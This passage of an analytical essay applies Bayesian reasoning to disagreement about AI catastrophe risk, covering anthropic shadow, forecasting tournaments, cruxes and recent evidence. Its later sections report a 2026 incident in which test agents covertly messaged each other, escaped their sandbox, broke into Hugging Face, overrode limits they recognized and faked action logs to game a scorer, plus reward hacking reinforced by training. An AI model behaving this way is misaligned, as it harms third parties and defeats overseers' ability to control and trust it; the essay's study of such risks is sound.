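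She could also *suspend judgment* and form no credence. This is honest about how little she knows, and it has no drawback for a philosopher. But Bayes' rule requires prior odds, so without them she couldn't say how a failed safety test should change her view. She would also have no estimate to share with Bob, who might have learned something from it. And people who suspend judgment still have to make decisions.

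A reasonable compromise is for forecasters to state a range and the single number they would use if forced to choose. Readers can then see how much of the estimate comes from the prior, and the forecasters can still act.

### Why nobody can expect to be persuaded

Ann might think that evidence about AI will probably become more alarming and that she should raise her estimate now in anticipation. If she really expects that on average, her estimate is already too low, because a rational person's later credence must equal her present one on average. For any claim H and any evidence E that might turn up,

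P(H) = P(E) × P(H | E) + P(not-E) × P(H | not-E)

If finding a piece of evidence would raise someone's credence in catastrophe, failing to find it must lower that credence. So she is making a mistake if rapid progress would raise her credence because AI is becoming powerful, and slow progress would also raise it because companies will cut corners to speed it up.

In a 2023 essay, Carlsmith drew practical limits from this rule. You should never think it more than 50% likely that your credence in something will later double, or more than 10% likely that it will rise tenfold. If Bob gave himself a 60% chance of doubling his credence of 0.15%, that possibility alone would contribute 0.18% to the average, more than his current credence. By the same reasoning, his chance of ever reaching Ann's 25% is at most 0.15/25, or 0.6%. Carlsmith asks people who dismiss the risk whether they are very confident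 that they will never end up worried, as their low credence requires.

There is no matching limit on how likely a credence is to fall. Someone at 10% can think it 60% likely that they will drop to 5%, as long as they expect to average 17.5% in the other cases. So the direction of the next change can be predictable even though the expected change is zero. A commenter on *You should update by +-1% on AI doom surprisingly frequently* imagines someone who gives doom a 50% chance, spread evenly over the next ten years. Nearly every week, that person's estimate should fall by about 0.1 percentage points, and a tiny chance of jumping to 100% balances these falls.

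Carlsmith thinks that people should generally expect to move toward the truth as evidence comes in, so a skeptic who keeps getting more worried has a warning sign. This advice is hard to apply to years without a catastrophe. In a dangerous world where the yearly risk is constant, people would become a little less worried after each such year, and so move further from the truth. Only the catastrophe itself would give them reason to make a large correction, and by then nobody would be left to make it.

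### Whether our own survival is evidence

A record without a catastrophe may seem to prove nothing if only survivors can consult it. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) made an argument of this kind about natural disasters in *Anthropic Shadow*. They use the term *anthropic shadow* for the part of possible history that nobody could observe, because every potential observer would be dead or would never have been born.

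They imagine a supervolcanic eruption that has a 50% chance of happening in a given period and leaves humanity only a 10% chance of surviving. Among histories with survivors, the share that contain an eruption is

(0.5 × 0.1) / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 1/11

or about 9%. The true chance is 5.5 times as high, so they conclude that people who rely on the historical record will underestimate the danger. The factor grows without limit as the chance of survival approaches zero. In their view, history should give us no confidence in any estimate for an event that would certainly kill everyone.

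Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, replies that this argument leaves out the evidence that survival itself provides. Among survivors, the record tends to show fewer disasters than the real rate would suggest, but long survival is also evidence that the rate is low, and the two effects cancel.

Suppose the example runs for 100 periods and the record contains nine eruptions. If the true rate were 50% per period, survivors would typically find about nine, but humanity's chance of surviving all 100 periods would be 0.55¹⁰⁰, or roughly 1 in 10²⁶. If the true rate were 9%, survivors would typically find fewer than nine, but the chance of surviving would be about 1 in 5,000. Anyone who raises the estimate to 50% because survivors see too few eruptions is ignoring how unlikely survival would be at that rate.

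The cancellation is exact. If each of n periods has an eruption with probability p, and people survive each eruption with probability q, the chance of seeing k eruptions and surviving them all is

(number of ways to place k eruptions in n periods) × pᵏ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ × qᵏ

The survival term, qᵏ, is the same for every value of p, so it cancels when we compare eruption rates. We can therefore use the observed frequency as we would for coin tosses. Ćirković and colleagues' own formula for a series of disasters contains the same term.

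Thomas supports this with a story about two observers. Jack lives on Earth and would not exist if an eruption had ended life there. Jill lives on Mars, which has no such eruptions, and learns everything Jack knows about Earth's history. Nobody would tell Jill to distrust the record, since she would have been around to see a fatal eruption. Jack has the same evidence, except that he knows he is Jack and she knows she is Jill, and Thomas argues that this difference has no bearing on volcanoes. Jack should therefore believe what his evidence supports, even though he could not have seen a different record.

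The forum post *Against Anthropic Shadow* reaches a similar conclusion by imagining a planet where catastrophes never kill anyone but sometimes turn the sky permanently from blue to green. People who still see a blue sky are in the same mathematical position as survivors, even though their existence was never at risk.

Thomas's argument depends partly on how people should reason about chances when the outcome affects how many observers exist, which is disputed. He thinks we should match our credences to the known chances in ordinary situations, without worrying about what someone would believe if they had no idea who or where they were. If he is right, the complaint against the first safety analysis of the Brookhaven collider was also overstated, because the Earth's long survival counts as evidence that cosmic collisions are safe. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom had tried to avoid relying on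 our survival when they estimated that the typical time between disasters that would destroy the Earth and everything near it was at least 2.5 billion years. Thomas recalculates their estimate with survival counted as evidence, which raises the lower limit to 4.5 billion years.

For AI, this means that the calculation about quiet years needs no correction for the fact that only survivors can make it. A Martian who shared Ann's prior and her assumption of a constant hazard would lower her credence in the dangerous world from 25% to 6% if humanity survived the next 75 years, and Ann should do the same. Ann and Bob can also estimate how often AI accidents happen from the record of nonfatal ones, without correcting for survivorship. But Thomas's Jack knows in advance how likely an eruption is to be fatal, whereas nobody knows how likely a serious AI accident is to become a catastrophe. Ann and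 Bob could therefore agree on the number of accidents and still disagree about that probability.

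## What forecasting experiments found about the disagreement

Since 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute has run several experiments on people who disagree about AI risk. Its researchers wanted to know whether such people could persuade each other and, if they couldn't, why they still disagreed.

### A tournament that rewarded persuasion

The institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were either superforecasters or experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics or other threats. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, they went through four stages of forecasting and discussion. The organizers rewarded accurate forecasts and explanations that made other people's forecasts more accurate, so participants had a reason to share important information.

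After four months of this, neither group had changed its forecasts much. The AI specialists ended at 3% for extinction and the superforecasters at 0.38%. For a wider category of AI catastrophe, the medians were 12% and 2.13%, a gap of 2.6 bits. The groups were closer on the near future. The superforecasters expected AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, in 2035, while the experts expected it in 2030.

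Some critics thought the tournament had been a poor test of persuasion. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) collects several of their complaints. The blogger Scott Alexander suspected that many participants were new to the arguments about AI extinction and faced too many other questions. Peter McCluskey, who took part, hadn't noticed anyone with substantial expertise in machine learning. Damien Laird wrote that discussion within teams declined over the months. Rosenberg and colleagues designed the institute's 2023 study partly to find out whether these complaints explained the result.

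### Eight weeks of adversarial collaboration

The 2023 study was an *adversarial collaboration*, in which people who disagree try to describe each other's views fairly and agree in advance on what evidence would change their minds. The 11 skeptics, nine superforecasters and two domain experts, had all put the chance of AI extinction below 1% in the tournament and had explained their forecasts well. The 11 people in the concerned group were AI safety researchers, or generalist researchers who knew a lot about AI, and the organizers expected each of them to give a figure above 10%. The organizers began their search for this group with recommendations from staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project.

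The institute asked the skeptics to read Holden Karnofsky's *Most Important Century* essays beforehand, and most of them attended question sessions with specialists in AI risk. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other side, and each had to summarize the other's position. Between calls, they argued on an online forum. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

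The concerned group's median fell from 25% to 20%, and the skeptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. The debate probably caused little of even this slight convergence, because GPT-4 had just come out and several concerned participants were reacting to the new attention to AI risk. The skeptics moved in no clear direction. Five raised their estimates because they had changed their minds and four lowered theirs, and the group's mean fell from 0.54% to 0.46% while its median rose.

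Participants changed their estimates for varied reasons. One skeptic raised part of an estimate after learning that somebody else was more worried than expected, which is the kind of update Aumann's model requires. The same skeptic later lowered their overall estimate from 3% to 2%, thinking that regulation might make AI stagnate. Another went from 0.1% to 0.2%, partly because they noticed that the definition covered a collapse before 2100 that led to extinction afterward. A third had estimated 0.2% directly, got about a hundredth of that by working through a series of questions from Joseph Carlsmith, and settled on 0.1%.

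Forecasters also disagreed a great deal within each camp. At the end, the skeptics ranged from 0.0001% to 2%, a spread of about 14 bits, which is nearly twice the distance between the two groups' medians. The most worried skeptic, at 2%, and the least worried member of the concerned group, at 2.4%, differed by only 0.3 bits. The difference between the groups can't come from one prior shared by all the skeptics and another shared by all the concerned, unless people in the same group also read the evidence very differently.

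### Whether the two sides understood each other

Rosenberg and colleagues considered four explanations for the lasting gap: the two sides might have misunderstood each other, expected different things by 2030, expected different things in the longer run, or disagreed about how the world works in general.

To check for misunderstanding, the researchers asked all the participants at the end to list the three best arguments on each side. The two groups' lists mostly matched. The concerned participants knew that the skeptics thought killing everyone would be very hard, distrusted long theoretical arguments and expected people to bring dangerous systems under control. The skeptics knew that the concerned participants expected rapid progress, thought alignment was a hard technical problem and worried that competition would make companies careless.

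But the skeptics missed one important argument, as a reader pointed out in a comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study. The concerned group said that many things have to go right for humanity to survive, and the skeptics included nothing like this in their account of the concerned group's views. Some participants also complained that the other side had misunderstood them. Rosenberg and colleagues call their evidence against misunderstanding "moderate" in one place and "strong" in another. "Moderate" seems right, because people can list someone's arguments without seeing why that person finds them convincing.

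### What would change a mind by 2030

If the two sides disagreed mainly about the next few years, events would settle much of the dispute fairly soon. The participants therefore looked for *cruxes*, questions whose answers would change someone's credence in catastrophe. They and the organizers suggested about 250. The organizers turned the most promising into 33 questions and asked participants to spend ten minutes forecasting each. They also asked for about an hour's work on each of four more detailed questions. For each question, participants estimated the chance that the event would happen and the chance of catastrophe if it did. The researchers then calculated what each person's estimate of catastrophe should be if it didn't.

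A good crux has to be both reasonably likely and important. Rosenberg and colleagues combine the two in a measure called *value of information*, which is how much a person expects the answer to improve their log score on the main question. Let U be the catastrophe and C the event in the crux. The measure uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which came up earlier in the comparison of two forecasters. For two probabilities p and q, it is

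D(p ‖ q) = p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − q))

The value of information is the average divergence over the two possible answers:

VOI = P(C) × D(P(U | C) ‖ P(U)) + P(not-C) × D(P(U | not-C) ‖ P(U))

Take someone who puts catastrophe at 25% and gives some reassuring event a 20% chance. If it happens, their estimate will drop to 6.2%, and if it doesn't, it will rise to 29.7%. These average out to 25%, as they must:

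0.2 × 6.2% + 0.8 × 29.7% ≈ 25%

With logarithms to base 2, the divergence is about 0.178 bits if the event happens and 0.008 bits if it doesn't, so

VOI ≈ 0.2 × 0.178 + 0.8 × 0.008 ≈ 0.042 bits

Most of this crux's value comes from its less likely answer. Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 25% would gain 0.81 bits on average from learning for certain whether it would happen, and resolving this crux would give them about 5% as much.

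Rosenberg and colleagues chose these numbers to match a real result. For the median member of the concerned group, the single most informative question was expected to provide 5.3% of the information they would gain from knowing the outcome. For the median skeptic the figure was 9.5%, but of a much smaller total, because someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 0.1% expects to gain only about 0.011 bits from knowing the outcome.

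For many commonly debated questions, learning the answer would not have changed the estimate of the median member of either group. These included whether the US economy would grow by at least 4% a year on average until 2030 and whether the US government would require developers to test AI systems before deploying them. The wording of some questions may explain this. Both groups considered instrumental convergence important, for example, but seeing four peer-reviewed demonstrations of it would not have changed either group's median estimate. One participant thought such demonstrations would be easy to produce.

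Each group most wanted to know whether people like themselves would change their minds. For the skeptics, the most valuable question was whether, in 2030, the median superforecaster from the tournament would put the chance of human extinction from AI at 5% or more. For the concerned group, it was whether at least three of five named alignment researchers would say they had halved their estimates of existential catastrophe. If they did, the median concerned participant's estimate would drop from 25% to 6%, but the median skeptic's wouldn't change. One skeptic said of these researchers, "They seem to think very differently to me".

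Adam Elga's account of peer disagreement predicts something close to this for people who disagree about a whole cluster of questions. Neither side treats the other's experts as peers on this subject, so neither learns much from them. If people whose judgment you trust become alarmed, they have probably seen something that would alarm you too, so the participants probably didn't mean they would follow their friends blindly.

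### Why the best shared crux settles so little

A question can matter a lot to one person without bringing two people closer together. Rosenberg and colleagues therefore use a second measure, *value of discrimination*, which is how much two people's disagreement should shrink on average once they know the answer. If their credences are a and b, they measure the disagreement as D(a ‖ b) + D(b ‖ a). This simplifies to

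disagreement = (a − b) × (log odds of a − log odds of b)

They multiply the gap in probability by the gap in bits. To average over the crux's two possible answers, they also need a single probability for the crux, which they get from the geometric mean of the two people's odds.

The best shared crux was whether METR, an organization that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group will conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI models can plan effectively how to copy themselves, acquire resources, and avoid being shut down outside the laboratory. Some version of this question was the best crux for 49 of the 121 possible pairs of a skeptic and a concerned participant. No other question was the best for more than seven.

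Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate its value with the pair for whom it had the median effect, a skeptic they call Blake and a concerned participant they call Yael:

| | Blake | Yael | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of catastrophe now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 |
| If evaluators find these abilities | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 |
| If they don't | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 |

Blake gives the finding a 15% chance and Yael gives it 31.5%. The geometric mean of their odds corresponds to 22.2%. With that probability, their disagreement falls by an average of 5.35% on the researchers' measure. Taking 5.35% off the gap of 22.7 points gives the published figure of 21.48. (Weighting the two gaps in the table directly gives about 21.7.)

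The expected change is small because Blake hardly reacts to either answer, so nearly all the movement has to come from Yael. But Yael can't expect to move in either direction on average:

0.315 × 30.5% + 0.685 × 19.4% ≈ 22.9%

The gap is expected to narrow only because Blake thinks the finding is less likely than Yael does, which puts their combined probability for it about 9.3 points below Yael's. Yael's estimate differs by 11.1 points depending on whether the finding occurs, so the expected narrowing is 0.093 × 11.1, or about one point. In log odds, the gap narrows even less, from 7.2 bits to an average of 7.1.

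If evaluators find these abilities, Blake and Yael will end up further apart. It is more likely that evaluators won't find them, which would bring the two closer by lowering Yael's estimate. The median skeptic would react much more strongly than Blake if the abilities were found, going from 0.1% to 1%, but gave that outcome only a 1% chance, so it adds little to the expected convergence. The question stays open until the end of 2030, though what current systems can do is already relevant evidence.

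One question can resolve most of a large disagreement, although Rosenberg and colleagues suggest this is unlikely because the people involved would then already disagree less. In one of their own illustrations, Alice puts extinction at 1% and Bob puts it at 40%. Both would say 90% if AI caused explosive economic growth by 2030, and less than 1% if it didn't. They disagree only because Alice gives such growth a 1% chance and Bob gives it 44%, so learning whether it happened would end almost all of their disagreement. The participants could have been in this position, but the low scores suggest that they weren't, at least for the events they thought of.

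The answers to some questions would even be expected to widen the disagreement. One question was whether the world economy would grow by more than 15% in any year before 2070. The concerned group's median estimate was 43%, and the skeptics' was 2%. Ten participants thought such growth would make a catastrophe more likely, eight thought it would make one less likely, and four saw no difference. Some took it as a sign that people had learned to control powerful AI, while others took it as a sign that dangerous AI was close. Even the concerned group split six to five, so people with similar estimates can disagree about whether the same evidence makes a catastrophe more or less likely.

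### Looking for better questions

Perhaps the participants didn't think of the right questions. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) tried another way of finding them. They asked 21 experts and three superforecasters which events would substantially change their estimates of AI risk, and what would matter next if those events happened. Each interview produced a tree of possible developments, and the researchers turned the trees into 75 questions with precise rules for deciding the answers.

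Eight superforecasters then judged how informative each question was about extinction from AI by 2100, which the study defined as a fall in the world population below 5,000 with AI as a proximate cause. McCaslin and colleagues compared 13 of the new questions with the ten most popular AI questions from two forecasting websites. Nine of the new questions were more informative than all ten popular ones. Among questions due to resolve by 2030, the new ones were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones.

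The most informative question, about AI causing large numbers of deaths followed by an ineffectual response, was 6.3% as informative as certainty. The figure was 3.6% for a question about whether, by 2030, AI systems would seriously restrict the lives of a large group of people, for example by freezing the assets of at least 1% of a country's population for more than a year. It was 0.3% for the best popular question, which was about success in aligning very advanced AI.

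Careful interviews can produce much better questions, but even the best question leaves most of the uncertainty unresolved. The comparison relies on the judgment of eight superforecasters, who were relatively skeptical about AI risk, and the results might be different with worried experts. In this study, too, the experts gave more weight to questions about alignment, while the superforecasters cared more about concrete harm.

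### Where the two sides part company

The organizers of the 2023 study also asked about other outcomes and longer periods. Here are some of the medians, with the gaps in odds expressed in bits:

| Outcome | Concerned | Skeptics | Gap in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI intentionally causes human extinction by 2100 | 12% | 0.02% | 9.4 |
| AI unintentionally causes human extinction by 2100 | 3% | 0.01% | 8.3 |
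| AI kills over 60% of humanity within five years, before 2100 | 32% | 1% | 5.5 |
| People use AI to cause human extinction by 2100 | 0.5% | 0.03% | 4.1 |
| Any of a wider set of severe harms by 2100 | 35% | 7.6% | 2.7 |
| Any of those harms within 1,000 years | 40% | 30% | 0.6 |

The gap is widest for the chance that an AI system kills everyone without anyone intending it, and much narrower for the chance that people use AI to kill. The skeptics thought misuse was more likely to cause a large drop in human well-being than the other group did, at 4% against 2%. So the disagreement seems to have little to do with general optimism. The skeptics find it especially hard to believe that an AI system would both acquire goals that led it to kill everyone and succeed.

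Requiring everyone to die explains some of the gap between the two sides, but not most of it. The median skeptic thought AI was far more likely to kill over 60% of humanity than to cause extinction or a permanent collapse. But the two sides still differed by 5.5 bits on the chance that AI would kill over 60% of humanity.

The two groups nearly agreed about the risk over 1,000 years but disagreed widely about its timing. The concerned group put most of the danger before 2100 and only 1% after 2200. The skeptics gave 7.6% to the years before 2100, 12% to the following century and 20% to the rest of the period. (These add up to nearly 40% instead of 30% because they are medians of separate answers.) The concerned group's median estimate of when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045. The skeptics' median was 2450, and three of them said never.

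The skeptics expected AI to outperform people in over 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100 but not to displace them for centuries. They thought the remaining tasks could be crucial, as the last few difficult situations have been for self-driving cars. They also expected robots to lag behind software, and they gave a 20% chance that people would build AI this capable by 2100 but not use it widely. The concerned group put that chance at 4%. Its members thought AI could act through computers or through people it paid or blackmailed, and would speed up its own development.

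Rosenberg and colleagues saw a more general difference behind these forecasts. Skeptics tended to start from the assumption that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned tended to start from the damage that humans, as a more intelligent species, have done to other animals. Teshi, a participant in the concerned group, noticed that the skeptics multiplied the chances of all the steps needed for extinction, whereas the concerned did the same for survival.

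Readers of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary questioned whether this is a difference in worldview. One asked whether the concerned group trusts long theoretical arguments on every subject or only on AI, where it might be making an exception for an idea it is attached to. Another thought that anyone who predicts a break with the past has to rely on theory, whether or not they usually favor it, because precedent supports the other side. A third replied that long arguments about the future are usually wrong, and that an argument that fails to persuade people with good forecasting records is probably not strong enough. Running the same experiment on a different subject could test the first suggestion, and the researchers list this among their ideas for future work.

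### How accurate the forecasters have been

By mid-2025, the answers to 38 of the tournament's 172 questions were known, and the Forecasting Research Institute compared them with the forecasts. Both groups had underestimated AI progress. An AI system reached gold-medal standard at the Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. The superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance and the experts 8.6%. The superforecasters had given probabilities of 9.3%, 7.2% and 20.1% to the scores that language models reached on three tests, while the experts had given 21.4%, 25% and 43.5%.

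One surprise, that AI improved faster than people expected, largely accounts for all four results. Their combined weight is therefore probably closer to that of one question, which would be between one and two bits in favor of the experts. If the results were independent, multiplying the ratios between the two groups' forecasts would give a likelihood ratio of about 65, or six bits.

It also concerns the speed of progress, and someone who misjudges that speed can still be right about the danger. It still counts somewhat against the skeptics in the 2023 study, because one of their main arguments was that AI capable of killing everyone would probably not arrive by 2100.

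Over all 38 questions, the superforecasters and the experts were about equally accurate. Both groups were too optimistic about climate technology. The superforecasters expected machines to remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024 and the experts expected 0.60 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. Both groups did far better than educated members of the public. But individual forecasters were no more accurate than either of two simple formulas, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended current trends.

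The institute also checked whether more accurate forecasters were more or less worried about the long run. It found correlations close to zero between accuracy and estimates of the various risks, so neither side of the AI debate can claim better judgment based on the record so far.

This is at most weak evidence that forecasting skill is irrelevant to long-run risk. Many of the 38 questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly, so they did little to separate good forecasters from average ones. With so few informative questions, the experiment could easily have missed a real connection.

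More answers will come in 2030. One question is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that artificial general intelligence exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%. If he does, that will be 3.2 bits of evidence for the experts' forecast, but if he doesn't, it will be only 0.12 bits for the superforecasters'.

### What such small groups can show

Most of the 22 participants in the 2023 study hardly changed their estimates. They were better placed to agree than most people who argue about AI, since they had moderators, plenty of time and an exact definition. The study is good evidence against the idea that informed people will soon agree about AI if they discuss it properly, because a few well-documented exceptions are enough to refute that idea.

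We can't infer from them how common such disagreement is, because the organizers chose people who disagreed and looked for the worried ones through a network where worry about AI is common. We can't infer it from Field's survey either, because most of the experts surveyed had at most heard of instrumental convergence, whereas these 11 skeptics had spent weeks on the arguments.

With 11 people in a group, chance also affects the details. Rosenberg and colleagues checked this by drawing many random groups of 11 from their participants, allowing the same person to appear more than once. The concerned group's most valuable questions stayed near the top of its ranking regardless of the draw, but most of the skeptics' ranking was noise. The study also had no comparison group that followed the news for eight weeks without debating, so nobody can say how much of the fall from 25% to 20% would have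 happened anyway. Participants wrote of the "risk-skeptic team" and the "risk-concerned team", and thinking in teams may have encouraged them to defend a side.

The participants' statements about what would change their minds are less reliable than their precision implies. One question asked whether AI would cause two disasters of increasing size by 2030. When members of the concerned group spent ten minutes on it, their median estimate of the chance of catastrophe, assuming the disasters happened, was 37%. When they spent about an hour on a more detailed version, it was 17%, so the disasters went from raising their estimate to lowering it. Concerned participants also tended to say that new AI policies would change their estimates only slightly, yet several lowered them substantially during the project because politicians had begun to pay attention to AI. One went from 60% to 30%, partly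 for this reason. An ideal Bayesian who learned that an event had happened would adopt the estimate they had given for that case.

Rosenberg and colleagues write that the two groups "started with different priors" and got little new evidence from talking. That may be true, but they didn't test it. The estimates of 25% and 0.10% at the start of the project already reflected years of reading, working and watching AI develop, so two people could have reached them from the same prior if they had learned different things or read the same evidence differently.

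In a more direct test, participants would take each main piece of evidence, such as the arguments for instrumental convergence or the behavior of existing models, and estimate how likely it would be in a dangerous world and in a safe one. Researchers could then estimate each person's prior odds by dividing their present odds by the resulting likelihood ratios. If most people had about the same prior odds, they would disagree mainly about what the evidence means. If the skeptics and the concerned were still seven or eight bits apart, their priors would explain the difference. The answers would be rough, and people might adjust them to fit the conclusions they already hold, so researchers would do best to collect them before asking for a probability of catastrophe.

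## Which evidence from AI systems separates the two worlds

When a new report about AI comes out, Ann and Bob need to ask how likely it would be in the dangerous world and in the safe one. People often consider only the dangerous world when the news is alarming and only the safe world when it is reassuring.

Evidence about what AI systems *can* do is usually little help in determining which world we live in. Both groups in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 study expected powerful AI by 2100, so a new record on a mathematics test is consistent with both worlds. Such a record matters mainly to someone whose low estimate depends on AI developing slowly.

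Evidence could be more informative if it bears on whether training gives AI systems harmful aims, whether people can find and repair such flaws, or whether companies and governments will respond to warnings in time. Ann and Bob disagree about all three, and an incident in July 2026 provided some evidence on each.

### The Hugging Face incident

OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could break into software. It gave the test to tens of thousands of *agents*, AI models that carry out long tasks on a computer by themselves. OpenAI meant each agent to work alone and without open access to the internet, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the agents gained administrator-level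 control of part of Hugging Face's live systems and downloaded four private code repositories.

OpenAI let three outside researchers examine what happened. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, concluded that the agents were mainly trying to cheat on the test. Many had tasks that were impossible to do in the intended way. They had already worked out how to produce the correct answers, but they believed that an automated scorer would also check how they got them. They attacked Hugging Face mostly to learn about this scorer. OpenAI wasn't using such a scorer, so the agents could have got full marks by just submitting the answers.

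The agents in the incident found previously unknown security flaws, divided up the work and kept the project going for days. This is strong evidence against the view that AI systems couldn't do this by 2026. But a safe world with highly capable AI would also contain agents with these abilities. The incident also has little bearing on the skeptics' argument that killing everyone would be very hard.

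### What the agents were trying to do

The evidence about aims is harder to interpret. Fortune (2026) reported in July that Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's own account, thought the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and was fairly cautious in finding out what it could do. The article added that the models may not have considered their work cheating.

The outside investigation, published a month later, makes that last suggestion hard to accept. Wijk and colleagues found strong evidence in a sample of transcripts that agents often recognized they were doing something unintended. They found no case in which an agent decided that attacking Hugging Face was part of its task. One agent wrote that the attack was out of scope but that it should continue because its task was impossible and its peers were taking part. At the height of the attack, more than 90% of the 533 agents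 active on the message board joined in.

In rare cases, ethical limits affected what the agents did. One agent refused to take part because it considered the activity malicious. Another avoided deleting or restarting Hugging Face's machines, though it kept using stolen credentials. A third proposed emailing the owner of a private dataset but dropped the idea when another agent objected that this would manipulate a real person.

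A worried reader can point out that these agents recognized a limit and overrode it, as people have long feared more capable systems would. Some agents also risked failing their own tasks to get information that would help the others, so trying to raise their own scores can't fully explain their behavior. Some tried to falsify the records of their actions, and about 7% of the transcripts the investigators examined contained faked entries, all of which were small tests.

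OpenAI interprets the incident more reassuringly, as an "outlier scenario" that needed impossible tasks, models that worked for a very long time, and messages that drew in other models. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. In preliminary experiments, running the models with the instructions and software from OpenAI's products could reduce their tendency to break into outside systems by a factor of more than 100. The agents also wrote openly about their plans to deceive, and in the cases Wijk and colleagues saw, they were trying to fool the automated scorer rather than people.

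The hundredfold drop is good evidence that the behavior depends on circumstances, which a company can control. OpenAI's account of how the behavior arose is less comforting. OpenAI found that the main model cheated and probed its computer environment more often as training went on, and that some of this behavior had earned rewards, which reinforced it. Worried researchers have predicted this kind of problem for years. But OpenAI also says that every leading language model games its rewards to some extent, and that it has fixed the vast majority of the cases it has found, which might also be true in a safe world.

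Suppose someone thinks an incident like this had a 60% chance of happening by now in the dangerous world and a 40% chance in the safe one. The likelihood ratio is 1.5, or about 0.6 bits. Ann's credence in the dangerous world rises from 25% to 33%, and Bob's rises from 0.15% to 0.22%. These probabilities are guesses, and someone could reasonably defend a ratio of 1.1 or 3. A ratio of 200 would be much harder to defend, because such incidents would have to be very rare in the safe world.

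The kind of misbehavior matters as well as the amount. A patient system that planned to seize power later would have a strong reason not to attack a well-known company in the meantime. Suppose Ann thinks the dangerous world is equally likely to contain patient or impulsive systems. She gives patient systems a 20% chance of such an incident and a 90% chance of catastrophe, and impulsive systems an 80% chance of the incident and a 70% chance of catastrophe. The incident then has a 50% chance in the dangerous world overall, so the likelihood ratio is 1.25 and her credence in that world rises to about 29%. But the incident also makes impulsive systems four times as likely as patient ones in the dangerous world, which lowers the chance of catastrophe there from 80% to 74%. Her overall estimate of the chance of catastrophe therefore rises only from 20% to about 22%.

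The record of what the agents did is also imperfect. Wijk and colleagues had more material than people could read, so they used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack, to analyze much of it. They caught it making many errors, and though they noticed no lies, they couldn't rule them out. They also checked passages by hand, so their main conclusions seem well supported, but Ann and Bob should both give less weight to the finer details.

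### How people responded

The months before the attack offer evidence about whether people respond to warnings in time. Here are the main events from OpenAI's report:

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| May | Agents in training leave messages for one another and get onto the internet without permission. An internal team notices some of this. |
| June 27 | A security alert leads staff to agents using the message board during a test. They advise that stopping the test isn't necessary. |
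| July 5 | Staff find that someone has gained administrator control of an internal system, and take it offline. |
| July 7 | Security tests resume after some repairs. |
| July 8 | Agents set up a new message board and get onto the internet again. |
| July 11–13 | Agents break into Hugging Face. |
| July 19–20 | OpenAI notices suspicious activity, connects it to the attack and begins to contain it. |

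People noticed parts of the problem several times before the attack, but the leaders responsible for handling incidents didn't understand what the message board meant. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this as a failure to act on several warnings. OpenAI says that, with hindsight, some early signals could have led to an earlier response.

The incident looks like one of the intermediate stages in which Matthew Barnett and his colleagues expect people to notice and correct problems, and it partly supports their view. The failure was visible and killed nobody, and OpenAI then disclosed it, planned new safeguards and gave outsiders more than a thousand unredacted transcripts. But the first repairs failed within days, and OpenAI detected the attack only after Hugging Face had locked the agents out. A skeptic who relies on people correcting mistakes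 needs to know how much slower the response could have been before the damage became permanent.

A public failure, like the announcement of a model too dangerous to release, may worry one person and reassure another, who expects it to frighten people into taking precautions. Ann and Bob could separate these effects by treating the failure and the later response as two observations. If OpenAI's new safeguards prevent similar attacks for several years while its models become more capable, that will count for the safe world, whereas continued attacks will count against it.

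### Whether people can repair the flaws

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, an August 2026 study by Anthropic researchers (Chen, Wen and Kirchner), is among the more encouraging pieces of evidence. The researchers asked whether AI agents could repair ten common flaws in other AI models, including deception, seeking power, agreeing with users' mistakes to flatter them, and exploiting loopholes in a goal.

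For each flaw, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a way of training the flawed model, tried it, and ran the retrained model through several tests of the flaw. It then used the results to choose its next idea. The agents weren't allowed to train on the tests or copy answers from a stronger model. The researchers also rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's general abilities, because a model can be made safe but useless by training it to refuse every request.

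The best methods reduced all ten flaws. Chen and colleagues also used a test that the agents had never seen, to check that the models hadn't merely learned to pass particular tests. The repaired models did better than the originals on that test too. The methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. In another trial, an agent trained an early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 to reduce all ten flaws at once. The resulting model had an alignment score of 65% on simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behavior, compared with 72% for the released version, which had gone through Anthropic's full training.

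This is what we would hope to see in a safe world, where people can find flaws and train them away, perhaps faster than new ones appear. Automating this kind of work may soon be practical, according to the paper. But many worried researchers would have expected the same result, because they seldom deny that training can remove a flaw people know how to measure. They worry about flaws that nobody has thought to test for, or that a capable system can hide. If the result had a 90% chance in the safe world and a 75% chance in the dangerous one, the likelihood ratio of dangerous to safe would be 0.83, which would cancel a little under half of the 0.6 bits from the Hugging Face incident.

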